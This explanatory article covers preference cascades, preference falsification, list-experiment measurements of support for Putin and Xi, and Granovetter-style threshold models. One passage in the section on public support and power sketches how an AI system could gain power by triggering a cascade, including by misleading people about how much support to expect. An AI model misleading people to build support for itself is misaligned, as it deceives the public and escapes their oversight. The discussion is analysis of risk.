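# Preference cascades and sudden shifts in public allegiance

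## What preference cascades are and why they matter to power

A preference cascade is a series of changes in what people openly support, in which each change makes the next one safer or more attractive. Social scientists use the idea to explain how a government, a rule or a custom can look secure for years and then lose public support within weeks. The economist Timur Kuran developed the best-known version, mainly to explain revolutions that surprised almost everyone, including their leaders.

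An invented example shows most of the parts of a preference cascade. Ten people work in an office where the manager holds a compulsory meeting at seven every Monday morning. All ten dislike the rule and would vote to drop it in a secret ballot. None has said so, because each assumes the others don't mind, and nobody wants to be known for complaining. They differ in how many colleagues must object before they will. Anna and Ben would each object once one colleague had. Carla would need two, David three, Ewa four, and so on up to the tenth person, who would object only after all nine others.

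This office would stay silent indefinitely if nothing disturbed it, because even Anna and Ben are waiting for somebody else to object first. Then one Monday Anna misses her train, arrives angry and announces that the meeting is a waste of time. Ben agrees with her. Two objectors are enough for Carla, three are enough for David, and by lunch all ten have come out against the meeting, though nobody's opinion of it has changed.

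A *private preference* is what a person would choose under a secret ballot, and a *public preference* is what they openly say or show they support. *Preference falsification* means showing a public preference that differs from the private one because of perceived social or political pressure, as all ten did until Anna spoke. A person's *threshold* is the share of others they must see or expect to take part before they join. Ben's is one in nine, and the last person's is nine in nine. *Expected support* is the share of the population that people believe backs a side, whether or not they are right. The *tipping point* is the level of participation or expected support beyond which each increase leads to another, which in this office is one person speaking up.

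Small changes to the story greatly change the outcome. Suppose Carla is a little more timid and needs three objectors instead of two. Anna complains and Ben joins her, but no one else does, leaving the two of them facing eight colleagues who seem perfectly happy. It now takes three speakers to start a cascade, where before it took one. Yet a visitor the week before would have found the same silence in both offices, and a secret ballot in either would have gone ten to nothing.

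Or suppose that Anna catches her train, but a false rumour goes round that four colleagues have already complained in writing. Anna, Ben, Carla, David and Ewa believe it and speak up. Five people are enough for the sixth to join them, and the rest follow. A mistaken belief about support has produced real support. Duck of Minerva's *Tunisia… Egypt… Yemen…*, a post on a political science blog, uses a similar example, a country of ten people, to explain Kuran's account of the fall of communism.

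### Persuasion and revelation

Public allegiance can shift through persuasion, which changes what people privately want, or through revelation, which changes what they openly show but not what they want. Only revelation happened in the office. If the ten had liked the Monday meeting from the start, Anna's outburst would have earned her some puzzled looks, and anyone who wanted the rule gone would have had to win colleagues over with reasons.

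The two are hard to tell apart from the outside, because the same act can follow from either. Kuran, in *Private and Public Preferences*, points out that joining a riot against the government shows that a person would rather riot than not, but doesn't show that he wants a different government. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2025), in *Preference Falsification*, gives the milder example of a friend who asked a senator she knew why he had voted against her confirmation to a government post. He replied that "more people supported you than voted for you". The vote decided her confirmation even though it was a poor guide to what senators thought of her.

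Private preferences can change at a different speed from the preferences people reveal in public. To change what they privately want, people usually have to absorb an experience or an argument, and converting one person does not convert the next. To reveal a preference they already hold, they need only a new belief about other people. A single visible event, such as a large crowd that the police leave alone, can give a whole city that belief in an afternoon. Because the discontent people reveal has built up over years, the speed of the public change is a poor guide to how long the private change took.

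American opinion on racial segregation is one of Kuran's cases. *Power Lies Trembling* (Ngo, 2025), an essay that reviews Kuran's 1995 book, repeats a 1970s survey finding that 18 percent of white respondents favoured segregation, but as many as 47 percent believed that most whites did. Kuran argues that white opinion had turned against segregation well before it ended, but that people did not know how many others had also changed their minds. The figures show that white respondents widely misjudged what others thought. They are weaker evidence that this misjudgement delayed reform, since the survey came after the main civil rights laws of the 1960s, and courts and an organised movement were also pushing for change in those years.

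The contrast in speed is a tendency, with exceptions on both sides. Persuasion can sometimes spread quickly. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes runs of identical choices in which people follow those ahead of them and disregard their own information, as a diner might walk past an empty restaurant into a full one. These people are using others' behaviour as evidence, not hiding their own views. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) applies a related idea to public fears about risk. Each time somebody voices a fear, it sounds more plausible to the next listener, and people repeat it partly because they believe it and partly to protect their reputations. In this kind of cascade, private and public preferences change quickly and together.

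People can be slow to reveal their hidden preferences. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the paper that set out his theory of revolution, Kuran (1989) grants that some deep conflicts come into the open gradually, as in long civil wars, but he sets those cases aside.

"Revelation" also only partly describes what happens late in a cascade, because some people begin to hide their preferences. In Kuran's account of Iran in 1978–79, many of the Shah's supporters joined Ayatollah Khomeini's camp as the Shah's defeat came to look likely. They still preferred the Shah, but they were now under pressure to support Khomeini and began to falsify their preferences. Those who preferred the Shah most strongly held out longest, some even after he had fallen, at great risk to themselves. An outsider therefore can't easily tell whether people who change their public position during a cascade are revealing a preference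 or hiding one. Sunstein reports hearing from several people in early 2025 that they had never liked diversity programmes and had been unable to say so until then. Some of them were surely telling the truth, but others may have been adjusting to a new climate.

### Where the idea came from

The French political writer Alexis de Tocqueville encountered this puzzle before anyone had modeled it, when he studied pre-revolutionary documents for his 1856 book on the French Revolution. According to Kuran's summary, he found that Louis XVI did not expect a revolt on the eve of 1789, and that the king saw his strongest support in the middle class, which was about to become the revolt's backbone. Yet Tocqueville also held that chance had played no part, and that the Revolution was "the inevitable outcome of a long period of gestation". Kuran quotes this passage and asks how an event can seem inevitable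 in hindsight when no one saw it coming. His answer is that people who dislike their government hide it for as long as the opposition looks weak. Their grievances come to light only when the government is already falling, and historians then have more than enough material to show that it was bound to fall.

The arithmetic came from work on neighbourhoods and crowds. Thomas Schelling, an American economist, studied tipping in neighbourhoods, where the departure of a few households prompts others to leave and a mixed street can end up segregated even though few of its residents wanted that. The sociologist Mark Granovetter then put thresholds at the centre of a general theory of crowds. Granovetter (1978) began by complaining that sociologists explained behaviour by settled norms and values, and tended to say that a new norm had "emerged" when a crowd did something those could not explain.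 Thresholds allow for another explanation, because two groups with almost identical members and the same opinions can still behave in opposite ways, as the two versions of the office illustrate.

Kuran combined this arithmetic with the idea that people hide what they want. He coined the term "preference falsification" in a 1987 article, *Chameleon Voters and Public Choice*, and in a second article that year he used the idea to explain why a policy can outlast its real support. His 1989 paper applied it to the revolutions in France in 1789, Russia in February 1917 and Iran. A few months after that paper appeared, the communist governments of Eastern Europe began to fall. In *Now out of Never*, Kuran (1991) argued that East Europeans, by hiding their hostility, had misled everyone, including themselves, and had given governments they despised "an aura of invincibility". His 1995 book, *Private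 Truths, Public Lies*, extended the argument to India's caste system and to race in the United States. The book defines a private preference as what a person "would express in the absence of social pressures", as quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*. In *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises*, Kuran (1995) argued that revolutions will inevitably continue to surprise people.

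The origin of the phrase "preference cascade" is less certain. Kuran's early word for the process was "bandwagon". Bikhchandani and colleagues made the word "cascade" familiar in economics, though their informational cascades are a different process. Kuran adopted the word during the 1990s and used it in the title of *Ethnic Norms and Their Transformation Through Reputational Cascades* (Kuran, 1998). "Preference cascade" seems to have grown out of this mixed usage as shorthand for a bandwagon in public preferences.

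By 2011, when protests spread from Tunisia across the Arab world, journalists were using the idea too. Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, traced the journalism about "Twitter revolutions" back to Granovetter, Schelling, Kuran and the political scientist Susanne Lohmann, and objected that it had left out important things. He noted that the idea appealed to people partly because thresholds are so easy to simulate on a computer. The same caution applies to the office example, since its ten thresholds were chosen to make the story work and nobody has a list of the real ones for a country.

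### Public support and power

Rulers depend more directly on public preferences than on private ones. In Kuran's 1989 account, the division of power between government and opposition depends on an average of what people publicly support, with very unequal weights. A lieutenant stationed in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote district. A regime that most people privately hate can therefore govern without much trouble while they pretend to support it, but it can lose control within days if enough influential people stop pretending.

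In a coup, this happens within hours. Ngo's essay draws on *Seizing Power*, a study of coups in Ghana by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues that officers want above all to end up on the winning side. Plotters who capture a radio station therefore announce that they have already won, and spend little time on the merits of their cause. Ngo adds that the announcement can work even if no listener believes it, as long as each thinks the others might. In the office example, Anna and her colleagues did believe the rumour. Someone can therefore gain power over people by persuading them only of what others are about to do.

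Preference cascades matter to writers on AI risk because an AI system, or a small group using one, might gain great power through the willing support of followers, voters, officials and soldiers. This route looks slower than a sudden seizure by force or hacking, since millions of people would have to change their allegiance. Opponents would see the change in polls and in what people say, and would have time to organise, as long as the change stayed gradual and visible support roughly matched real support. A cascade would break both conditions. In its long first stage, people change their minds but keep quiet about it, which might leave little public trace. The visible shift that follows might be over before anyone has settled on a response.

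Warning signs may be of limited help in predicting a cascade. Sunstein (2019), in *#MeToo As A Revolutionary Cascade*, argues that even an observer who knew everyone's hidden preferences and thresholds could not foresee who would influence whom, and in what order. If that is right, anyone trying to start a cascade would also have difficulty finding the tipping point.

Anna's outburst succeeded because nine colleagues already agreed with her. An AI system without such hidden support would first have to build it through persuasion, which is slow, or mislead people about how much support to expect, as the rumour did.

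The historical cases also come from a selective sample. Kuran acknowledges that he studied only revolutions nobody foresaw, much as medical researchers study why seemingly healthy people die suddenly of heart attacks. Such research can explain how a collapse arrives without warning, but estimating the odds of one would also require counting the unpopular governments whose subjects kept quiet.

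## Preference falsification and how it is measured

At a hypothetical village meeting, the mayor asks everyone who wants a new dam to raise a hand, and nearly everyone does. Marta opposes the dam but raises her hand because the mayor employs her brother. She is falsifying her preference, since she would vote no in a secret ballot. Several of her neighbours are doing something else that is easy to mistake for preference falsification.

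Pavel is against the dam too, and he stays at home. This is self-censorship, because he withholds his view without pretending to hold another. In polls, people like Pavel refuse to answer or say "don't know". *In Search of Self-Censorship* (2020) applies one rough test, comparing how often citizens skip questions about the regime with how often they skip harmless political ones.

Tomas has no opinion about the dam and raises his hand because the man beside him did. He is apathetic and would leave a secret ballot blank. Lena opposed the dam last year but changed her mind after visiting the site. She is a sincere convert and would also vote yes in secret. The village engineer tells the meeting that the rock will hold, although he has found a crack in it. Kuran calls this knowledge falsification, because the engineer is misstating what he knows, though he may well want the dam. Kuran thinks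 preference falsification and knowledge falsification usually go together, since Marta, who raised her hand despite opposing the dam, will need reasons if anyone asks why. Children who hear only those reasons may grow up sincerely wanting the dam.

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group misjudge what most of the group thinks. It doesn't require anyone to pretend. The white Americans who misjudged one another's views on segregation were mostly willing to tell an interviewer that they did not favour it. People can also pretend without misjudging one another. Villagers might all know that everybody hates a dam and still vote for it if the mayor can evict anyone who objects. An accurate count of opinions could change behaviour where people misjudge one another, which later experiments have tested, but the villagers would learn nothing new from it.

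### How a list experiment works

A secret ballot would reveal preferences that people hide in public, but rulers who depend on people hiding them seldom hold an honest one. Researchers mostly have to rely on surveys, in which a stranger records people's answers. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) lists four conditions that must all hold before a question's sensitivity distorts the answer. Respondents must have somebody in mind, such as the state, their neighbours or themselves. They must think that this party could learn or guess their answer, that it prefers a particular answer, and that a different one would have bad consequences for them. A list experiment is meant to remove the second condition by making it impossible to work out what most individuals think.

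Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2017), in *Is Putin's popularity real?*, used the method in early 2015 to check Vladimir Putin's approval ratings. In each of their surveys, they randomly divided about 1,600 people into two groups. The control group saw the names of three politicians, Vladimir Zhirinovsky, Gennady Zyuganov and Sergei Mironov, and said how many they generally supported, but not which. The treatment group answered the same question about a list that also included Putin.

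In January the control group supported 1.11 politicians on average and the treatment group 1.92. Because chance alone had divided them, the treatment group would also have averaged about 1.11 if Putin's name had been missing. Each Putin supporter added one to the count and everyone else added nothing, so the difference between the two averages estimates the share who supported him:

1.92 − 1.11 = 0.81, or 81 percent.

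In a list experiment on support for Putin, interviewers asked people how many politicians on a list they supported, but not which ones. An interviewer who heard the answer "two" could not tell whether Putin was one of the two. One randomly chosen group got a list that included Putin, another got the same list without him, and the difference between their average answers gave an estimate of his support. That estimate was 81 percent, compared with 86 percent when interviewers asked about him directly. The gap of five points is the estimate of preference falsification, and it was small enough to have arisen by chance.

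### Noise, giveaway answers and undercounting

List experiments give respondents privacy, but their estimates are much less precise than those from direct questions. Blair and colleagues worked through an example survey of 2,000 people in which half truly hold the sensitive view and direct questions overstate it by ten points. The standard error, a measure of how far chance typically throws an estimate off, is 1.1 points for the direct question and 4.1 for the list experiment. The list experiment would need 28,000 people to match the direct question's precision. It is less precise because only half the sample sees the sensitive item and the other items on the list add variation.

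A direct question can therefore give a more accurate estimate than a list experiment even when some people lie. According to the corrected figures in *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, with 1,000 respondents, falsification has to shift the direct answer by more than 5.6 points before the list becomes the better choice. Researchers can reliably detect falsification in a sample that size only if it exceeds 16 points. They can halve the variance of the list estimate by giving everyone two different lists and putting the sensitive item on only one of them. Comparisons between groups remain very difficult. With 2,000 respondents, a standard list experiment can reliably detect a difference between two groups only if it exceeds 20 points.

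Some answers can also reveal a person's opinion. Someone in the treatment group who supports none of the four politicians has to say "zero", which shows that he doesn't support Putin. Survey researchers call this a floor effect. They call the equivalent problem, when someone supports everything on the list, a ceiling effect. Careful researchers choose items that few people would accept or reject together. LSE's *Do Russians tell the truth when they say they support the war* (2022) describes a list that included the actions of Russian forces in Ukraine, monthly payments to poor families, the legalisation of same-sex marriage and state measures to prevent abortion. Few people are likely to support both of the last two.

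The most awkward weakness of list experiments is artificial deflation, in which respondents tend to count too few items as a list gets longer. The treatment group always has the longer list, so undercounting lowers the estimate for the sensitive item and looks like falsification. Researchers can check for it with a placebo item that nobody has reason to lie about. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) warns that techniques for drawing out honest answers sometimes confuse people or make a question seem more sensitive.

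### Support for Putin before and during the war

Frye and colleagues ran the list experiment on support for Putin in January 2015 and again in March, each time with a second list that replaced the other living politicians with Stalin, Brezhnev and Yeltsin. All four estimates of his support fell between 79 and 81 percent, compared with 86 and 88 percent when people were asked directly. As a placebo, they tested support for Fidel Castro, whom Russians could presumably praise or criticise without fear. His support was also lower on a list than in answer to a direct question, by nine points, so undercounting by the list method could explain the whole of Putin's gap.

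The team's later results were much less clear. *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2023) reports surveys from November 2020 to June 2022, a period that included the arrest of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny and the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The table shows some of the estimates, in percent. Where it gives two list figures, they come from different control lists.

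| Survey | Person | Direct question | List experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Putin | 86 | 81 and 79 |
| February 2021 | Navalny | 20 | 21 and 15 |
| March 2021 | Putin | 63 | 40 and 44 |
| March 2021 | Castro | 56 | 34 |
| June 2021 | Putin | 69 | 46 and 48 |
| June 2021 | Brezhnev | 61 | 39 |
| June 2022 | Putin | 84 | 63 and 55 |
| June 2022 | Castro | 54 | 40 and 23 |

Frye and colleagues find it more plausible that the 2021 lists undercounted support for everyone than that about a fifth of Russians lied about supporting Putin. On this reading, Putin was roughly as popular as the polls indicated, although his list figure taken alone suggests that most Russians did not support him. Castro's and Brezhnev's list figures were also 22 points below their direct figures. If fear explains Putin's gap, Russians must have been about equally afraid to admit that they did not support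 Castro, who was dead, or Brezhnev, who had died in 1982. They must also have felt free to speak about Navalny, whom the state had just jailed, since his direct and list figures nearly match. If the lists did undercount everyone, Navalny was considerably more popular than people admitted.

A rough correction is to subtract the gap for Castro, the placebo, from Putin's. In June 2022 the lists of names put Putin 21 points below his direct figure and Castro 14 points below his, which leaves seven points of possible falsification. The lists that used everyday statements instead of names had gaps of 29 points for Putin and 31 for Castro, which leaves none. This assumes that lists deflate support for everyone equally, but the researchers concede that the effect may differ between politicians. If it does, these experiments can't be used to determine anyone's true popularity. They are better evidence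 of change over time, and Putin's support rose sharply after the invasion on both kinds of question.

The LSE article concerns support for the war itself. In an online sample of 3,000 Russians, 71 percent backed the war when asked directly and 61 percent did so in the list experiment. The gap was largest among people who relied on television for news. Undercounting lowered Castro's figure by about the same amount in 2015, so the ten-point gap is weak evidence of fear. The gap could also be too small. Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues (2022), in *Endogenous Popularity*, ran a similar online list experiment on Putin and found signs that the list exaggerated his support.

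Direct poll results have changed little since. IStories (2024), a Russian news outlet, reports that 85 to 87 percent of respondents approved of Putin in that year's monthly surveys by the Levada Center, the pollster Frye's team also used. According to Riddle's *Russians want peace but on their own terms*, University of Helsinki researchers used another indirect method, a conjoint experiment, to study views of possible peace agreements in the summer of 2025. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between packages whose terms vary at random, so no single choice reveals what someone thinks of any one term. The method is better suited to measuring which concessions Russians would accept than whether they support their president.

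### China: two surveys and a purge

Direct surveys in China regularly find that about nine in ten citizens support the government. List experiments have produced a wide range of lower figures. Hickel collects five of these experiments in *Support for government in China*. In one, trust in the national government was only four points lower than when people were asked directly. In others, trust in national leaders or institutions was between 62 and 77 percent. The studies asked about different things, so the differences in their results are not due only to differences in honesty.

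One of the five, by Carter, Carter and Schick (2024), suggests that falsification is widespread. They ran two online surveys in June and November 2020, each with about 2,000 people, and matched both samples to the census by age, gender, income and province. When asked directly in June, 94 percent said they supported Xi Jinping, 91 percent said the government worked for the people, and 86 percent said China's system of government was best. In the list experiments, these figures fell to between 65 and 70 percent for Xi, about 65 percent for the government, and just over half for the system.

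The questions about protest produced an even larger difference. In June, 64 percent said they would not join a protest against the government, and only 8 percent of those, or about 5 percent of the whole sample, gave fear as the reason. On the lists, nearly 40 percent agreed that fear kept them from protesting.

Carter and her co-authors regard their estimates of support as upper limits, because people who worry about online surveillance might not trust a list experiment either. They also describe falsification in China as nearly three times the Russian level, but that comparison uses Russian figures from 2015. By 2021, list experiments in Russia also showed gaps of around 20 points, which Frye's team attributed mostly to undercounting. If Chinese respondents undercounted to the same degree, much of the Chinese gap of more than 25 points would disappear.

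Differences between ethnic groups are harder to dismiss as undercounting. When asked directly, members of ethnic minorities were more likely than the Han majority to say they supported Xi. In the list experiments, their support was about 20 points lower than that of the Han. Undercounting that affected everyone equally would have lowered support in both groups without changing their order. Fear would reverse the order, since minorities face much harsher repression. List experiments are poor at comparing groups, but the pattern appeared in both surveys.

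People may also give insincere answers for reasons other than fear. China Leadership Monitor raises the concern that some Chinese citizens treat a survey as a test with right and wrong answers, like the tests on party ideology they took at school. A person who gives the expected answer out of habit might not be hiding any opposition.

Researchers used a political purge to study preference falsification in China without list experiments. On the evening of 25 September 2006, national television announced that Chen Liangyu, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai, had been dismissed for corruption. Chen had been popular in the city, and most foreign media saw a power struggle behind his fall. Interviewers for a national survey had spoken to 119 people in Shanghai before the announcement and spoke to another 281 after it.

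Jiang and Yang (2013), in *Lying or Believing?*, compared the two groups, using changes in other provinces over the same weeks as a baseline. They separated blunt questions, such as whether following the government can ever be wrong, from questions less obviously related to the purge. These other questions asked how happy people were, whether the courts always agreed with the government on major cases, and who had gained most in the past ten years. People who believed the official story should have given more loyal answers to the blunt questions and, if anything, been happier about a corrupt official's fall.

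In Shanghai, expressed support rose by up to 35 percent of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. The index that Jiang and Yang call actual support, built from the less obvious questions, fell by 50 to 60 percent of a standard deviation. After the announcement, people also gave more loyal answers when the interviewer was older and could more easily be mistaken for an official. The interviewer's age had made no clear difference before the announcement.

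Jiang and Yang also considered sincere conversion, in which Shanghai's residents might have been sad to lose Chen but come to respect a national leadership strong enough to remove him. In that case they should have wanted the state to run more industries and felt more hopeful about their own finances, but neither increased. This makes conversion less likely, though the measure of actual support is still indirect, because a person can be miserable about losing a local leader and still back the government that dismissed him. The results also rest on one event and a small group of earlier interviews.

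The gap between expressed and actual support widened most among the wealthy, the college-educated, daily internet users and state employees. These people had good reason to doubt the official story and a lot to lose by saying so. Employees of private firms also lost faith after the purge, but they did not feign extra loyalty. Jiang and Yang conclude that the first open calls for change may come from people who depend less on the state or have less to lose. In 2020, however, Carter and her co-authors found that college-educated people supported the government more than others did, even in list experiments. The people who most hide their views during a purge may therefore not be the most opposed in ordinary times.

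### Hidden opposition and hindsight

After a government falls, observers can claim that its people had opposed it all along but hidden their views. They can also claim hidden opposition when nobody protests, so the claim explains little about either outcome. Later testimony is a poor check, because people who were content under the old order now have a reason to hide it. Jiang and Yang make a related criticism of the scholarship. Influential theories rested on the assumption that falsification was constant and pervasive in dictatorships, while the strongest evidence came from personal accounts and close studies of particular places.

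The charge weakens any argument that infers hidden opposition from the collapse alone. Answering it requires evidence from before the outcome was known, such as the surveys that East German researchers carried out before 1989. The Russian and Chinese studies meet that standard because their data were collected while both governments were firmly in power.

Studies indicate that preference falsification exists but varies a great deal. Blair and colleagues compared direct questions with list experiments in 21 studies of support for authoritarian regimes and found that people overstated their support by an average of 14.2 points. For a new case, their model gives only an even chance that the true figure lies between 4.5 and 23.9 points, so the average is a poor guide to any one country. The average may also be too high, because undercounting in the list experiments could have inflated many of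 the gaps.

The measurements from Russia and China do not establish opposition nearly as widespread as in the office with the Monday meeting, where all ten people secretly opposed the rule. Even the lowest wartime list estimate of support for Putin was 55 percent, and there were good reasons to think it too low. In China, the study that found the most falsification still put Xi's support at about two-thirds of respondents. If that study is right, hidden opposition in China runs to hundreds of millions of people, most of whom would tell a pollster that they were satisfied. A government can therefore have widespread real support and widespread hidden opposition at once.

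Buckley and colleagues used experiments to test whether a ruler's apparent popularity itself makes people approve of him. To the extent that it does, a government could quickly lose even sincere support when people stop believing that others support it.

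## Threshold models of collective behavior

If support for a ruler depends partly on how many others seem to support him, counting private opinions won't show how many people will act on them. Granovetter built his 1978 model to explain how private opinions translate into collective action. It applies to choices with two options, such as joining a riot or staying out, where the costs and benefits depend on how many others have joined. His main example is a riot, where a larger crowd makes each rioter less likely to be arrested, but he also meant the model to cover strikes, voting, migration and walking out of a boring lecture.

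Each person has a threshold, the share of the crowd that must be rioting before they join. Someone with a threshold of zero, whom Granovetter calls an instigator, will riot even if no one else does. F(x) is the share of people whose thresholds are at or below x. If 30 percent of a crowd have thresholds of 20 percent or less, then F(20%) = 30%.

Suppose a share x(t) of the crowd has joined by round t. In the next round, the rioters will be everyone whose threshold is at or below x(t), which gives the model's single equation:

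x(t+1) = F(x(t))

In the crowd just described, 20 percent participation in one round leads to 30 percent in the next. Growth stops at an equilibrium, where x = F(x) and the number who have joined equals the number willing to take part at that level. On a graph of F(x) against x, these are the points where the curve meets the diagonal. Where the curve is above the diagonal, more people are willing to join than have joined, and the crowd grows. Where it is below, the crowd shrinks if people are free to leave.

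An equilibrium is stable if the curve crosses the diagonal from above to below as x increases. If a few extra people join, they will drop out again, and if a few leave, others will take their places. A crossing from below to above is a tipping point, an unstable equilibrium where a small rise in participation leads to further growth and a small fall to further decline. The curve's slope is below 1 at a stable equilibrium, where each extra participant brings in fewer than one more, and above 1 at a tipping point.

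### One person's threshold

Granovetter's first example has 100 people in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on through 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which prompts the person with threshold 1 to join. Each new rioter then brings in the next, until all 100 are rioting.

If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the instigator still breaks the window, but everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters, so the riot ends with one. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51. Granovetter imagines a newspaper describing the first event as the work of "a crowd of radicals" and the second as that of a lone troublemaker among solid citizens, although the two crowds share 99 members.

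The quiet crowd is also very close to a riot. If any second person joined by accident, two rioters would be enough to draw in anyone with a threshold of 2, and the riot would spread to everyone.

Judging by outcomes can even make the less eager of two groups look more eager. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, imagine a group in which everybody has a threshold of one. All of them are eager to act, but nothing happens because nobody will go first. Granovetter's first crowd is much less eager on average, yet everyone in it riots.

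Granovetter also cites interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom did not think stealing cars was right or particularly want to do it. They joined in because a boy who refused lost status once the others had started. Their low thresholds had little to do with wanting to steal. Kuran later similarly traced thresholds for protest partly to hidden preferences.

### The spread of thresholds

Evenly spaced thresholds are artificial, so Granovetter also tried a normal distribution, or bell curve. He fixed the average threshold at 25 percent and varied the standard deviation, which measures how widely thresholds spread around that average. Thresholds below zero count as zero.

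With a standard deviation of 12, the curve meets the diagonal at about 4.0, 8.6 and 100 percent. Participation that starts at zero rises to about 4 percent and stops. The tipping point is about 8.6 percent, so if an outside event raised participation to 9 percent, everyone else would follow, but at 8 percent it would not grow.

A wider spread gives more people thresholds near zero, which raises the lower part of the curve and brings the two lower crossings closer together. At a critical standard deviation they merge, and the curve touches the diagonal there without crossing it, so F(x) = x and the slope of F is 1. Solving these two equations gives a critical standard deviation of 12.22, with the curve touching the diagonal at 6.2 percent participation. Granovetter reported approximately 12.2. Above the critical value, no low equilibrium remains to stop participation from growing. The table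 gives the final participation for several spreads when nobody participates at the start.

| Standard deviation of thresholds | Final participation (percent) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 |
| 12 | 4.0 |
| 12.2 | 5.5 |
| 12.3 | 100 |
| 30 | 99 |
| 50 | 90 |

The populations with standard deviations of 12.2 and 12.3 are almost the same. At any level of x, the shares of people with thresholds at or below it differ by no more than 0.2 percentage points, too little for an ordinary opinion poll to detect. Yet about one person in eighteen joins in the first population and everybody joins in the second. Participation falls again at much wider spreads because more people have thresholds too high for the crowd to reach. Granovetter conceded that he had no obvious sociological explanation for the jump, which comes purely from adding up individual decisions.

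### Random crowds and the 2026 exact solution

These calculations assume that a crowd has exactly the stated mix of thresholds. Granovetter also considered a city where 1 percent of residents have each threshold from 0 to 99, and where crowds of 100 gather at random. A crowd has a 37 percent chance of containing no instigator, and a 14 percent chance of containing one instigator but nobody with a threshold of 1. About half of all crowds will therefore produce one rioter or none, so two cities with identical residents can have very different histories of rioting by chance.

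A city where crowds gather more often has more chances for a riot to start. If each gathering has a 10 percent chance of becoming a large riot, ten gatherings have a 65 percent chance of producing at least one. Granovetter offered this as a possible reason why American cities with larger Black populations had more riots in the 1960s. The explanation would work even if their residents were no readier to riot than people elsewhere.

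Fontanari (2026), in *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population*, worked out the probability of every possible outcome for a crowd of any size. He starts with one instigator in a population of N and draws everyone else's threshold at random. For the cascade to stop at exactly k people, k − 1 others must join without the recruitment stalling on the way, and everyone else must have a threshold above k. The probability is

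P(k) = C(N−1, k−1) × Q(k) × [1 − F(k/N)]^(N−k)

Here C(N−1, k−1) is the number of ways to choose the k − 1 people who join, Q(k) is the probability that they join in an unbroken sequence, and the last factor is the probability that all the others stay out. Fontanari finds Q(k) by starting from Q(1) = 1 and, for each larger group, subtracting from 1 the chance of stalling at any smaller size. When all thresholds are equally likely, this simplifies to Q(k) = k^(k−2) / N^(k−1). Setting k = N gives a 1/N chance that everyone joins.

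If thresholds are drawn at random, Granovetter's full riot of 100 people happens only one time in a hundred, even when the crowd is guaranteed an instigator. About half of such crowds end with only one or two rioters, and the average is about 12. The average grows roughly with the square root of the population, so a city of a million would average around 1,250 rioters, a little over 0.1% of the population.

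Fontanari then varies the mix of thresholds using the rule F(x) = x^α. Low thresholds are common when α is below 1 and rare when it is above 1. In an infinitely large population, the outcome jumps from nobody joining to everybody joining as α falls below 1. In a finite population of N people, this change happens over a narrow range of α, whose width shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

The jump disappears when the population includes a lasting group of very reluctant people. Participation then rises smoothly from zero as low thresholds become more common, and it never reaches everyone. As the population size N grows, the range over which chance matters narrows much more slowly, in proportion to 1/ln N. Going from a hundred people to a million narrows it only threefold, compared with a hundredfold without such a group. Whether a threshold model predicts a sudden shift can therefore depend on people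 who are nowhere near joining.

The exact solution does not cover bell-shaped distributions like Granovetter's, in which a single instigator is not enough to set off a large cascade. Macy and Evtushenko simulated that case, drawing 100 random crowds of 100 people at Granovetter's critical spread of 12.2. A quarter of the crowds reached nearly full participation and the rest failed.

### Who can see whom

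The model so far assumes that people respond to the crowd as a whole, but most people pay more attention to their friends. Granovetter gives the example of a man with a threshold of 50 percent in a crowd where 48 of 100 people are rioting. If they were all strangers, he would stay out. But suppose 20 of the 100 are his friends, 15 of those friends are rioting, and he counts each friend twice. The weighted count is then 63 rioting and 57 not rioting, or 52.5 percent in favour, so he joins.

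When Granovetter's team simulated friendships in the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, the riot usually stopped at one person instead of spreading to all 100. The next person often gave too little weight to those already rioting to reach their own threshold. The altered crowd, which had stopped at one rioter before friendships were added, rarely got beyond five or ten.

Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, wanted to explain why small shocks occasionally cause very large cascades. He replaced the crowd with a sparse network of random ties, where each person looks only at his own contacts. According to Karsai, Iñiguez and colleagues (2016), in *Local cascades induced global contagion*, he classified people as "vulnerable" if a single active contact is enough to move them, and "stable" if they need more. A person who joins when 20 percent of his contacts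 have joined is vulnerable if he has five contacts, but stable if he has six, because one in six is less than 20 percent.

More ties can therefore help or hinder a cascade. Too few leave the network in separate pieces, so a cascade cannot spread far, while too many make one active contact too small a share of anyone's circle to matter. Min and San Miguel (2023), in *Threshold Cascade Dynamics in Coevolving Networks*, report that large cascades are possible only within a range of average connectedness. The upper limit depends on people responding to the share of their contacts who have joined. If they respond to the number instead, more contacts make them more likely to join.

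Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, distinguish between simple and complex contagions. A simple contagion, such as a rumour or a disease, can spread through one contact. A complex contagion is a behaviour that people take up only after several of their contacts have, such as joining a risky movement or buying an unproven technology. Long ties, which link otherwise distant groups, spread simple contagions very well but can slow complex ones.

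Suppose each resident of a long street knows the two nearest neighbours on either side and will join a banned march once two people they know have joined. The residents of houses 1 and 2 join first. The resident of house 3 knows both and follows, then the resident of house 4 follows those of houses 2 and 3, and so on down the street. If the resident of house 1 instead loses touch with the resident of house 3 and befriends somebody in house 500, the residents of houses 3 and 500 each know only one marcher. Neither joins, and the march stops at two people, although news of it would spread faster than before.

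Complex contagions need wide bridges, Centola and Macy's term for several overlapping ties between one group and the next. Neighbourhoods have many of them, which may be one reason social movements often spread geographically. Wide bridges can also form over long distances, and *Complex contagions* (2022) gives Facebook as an example.

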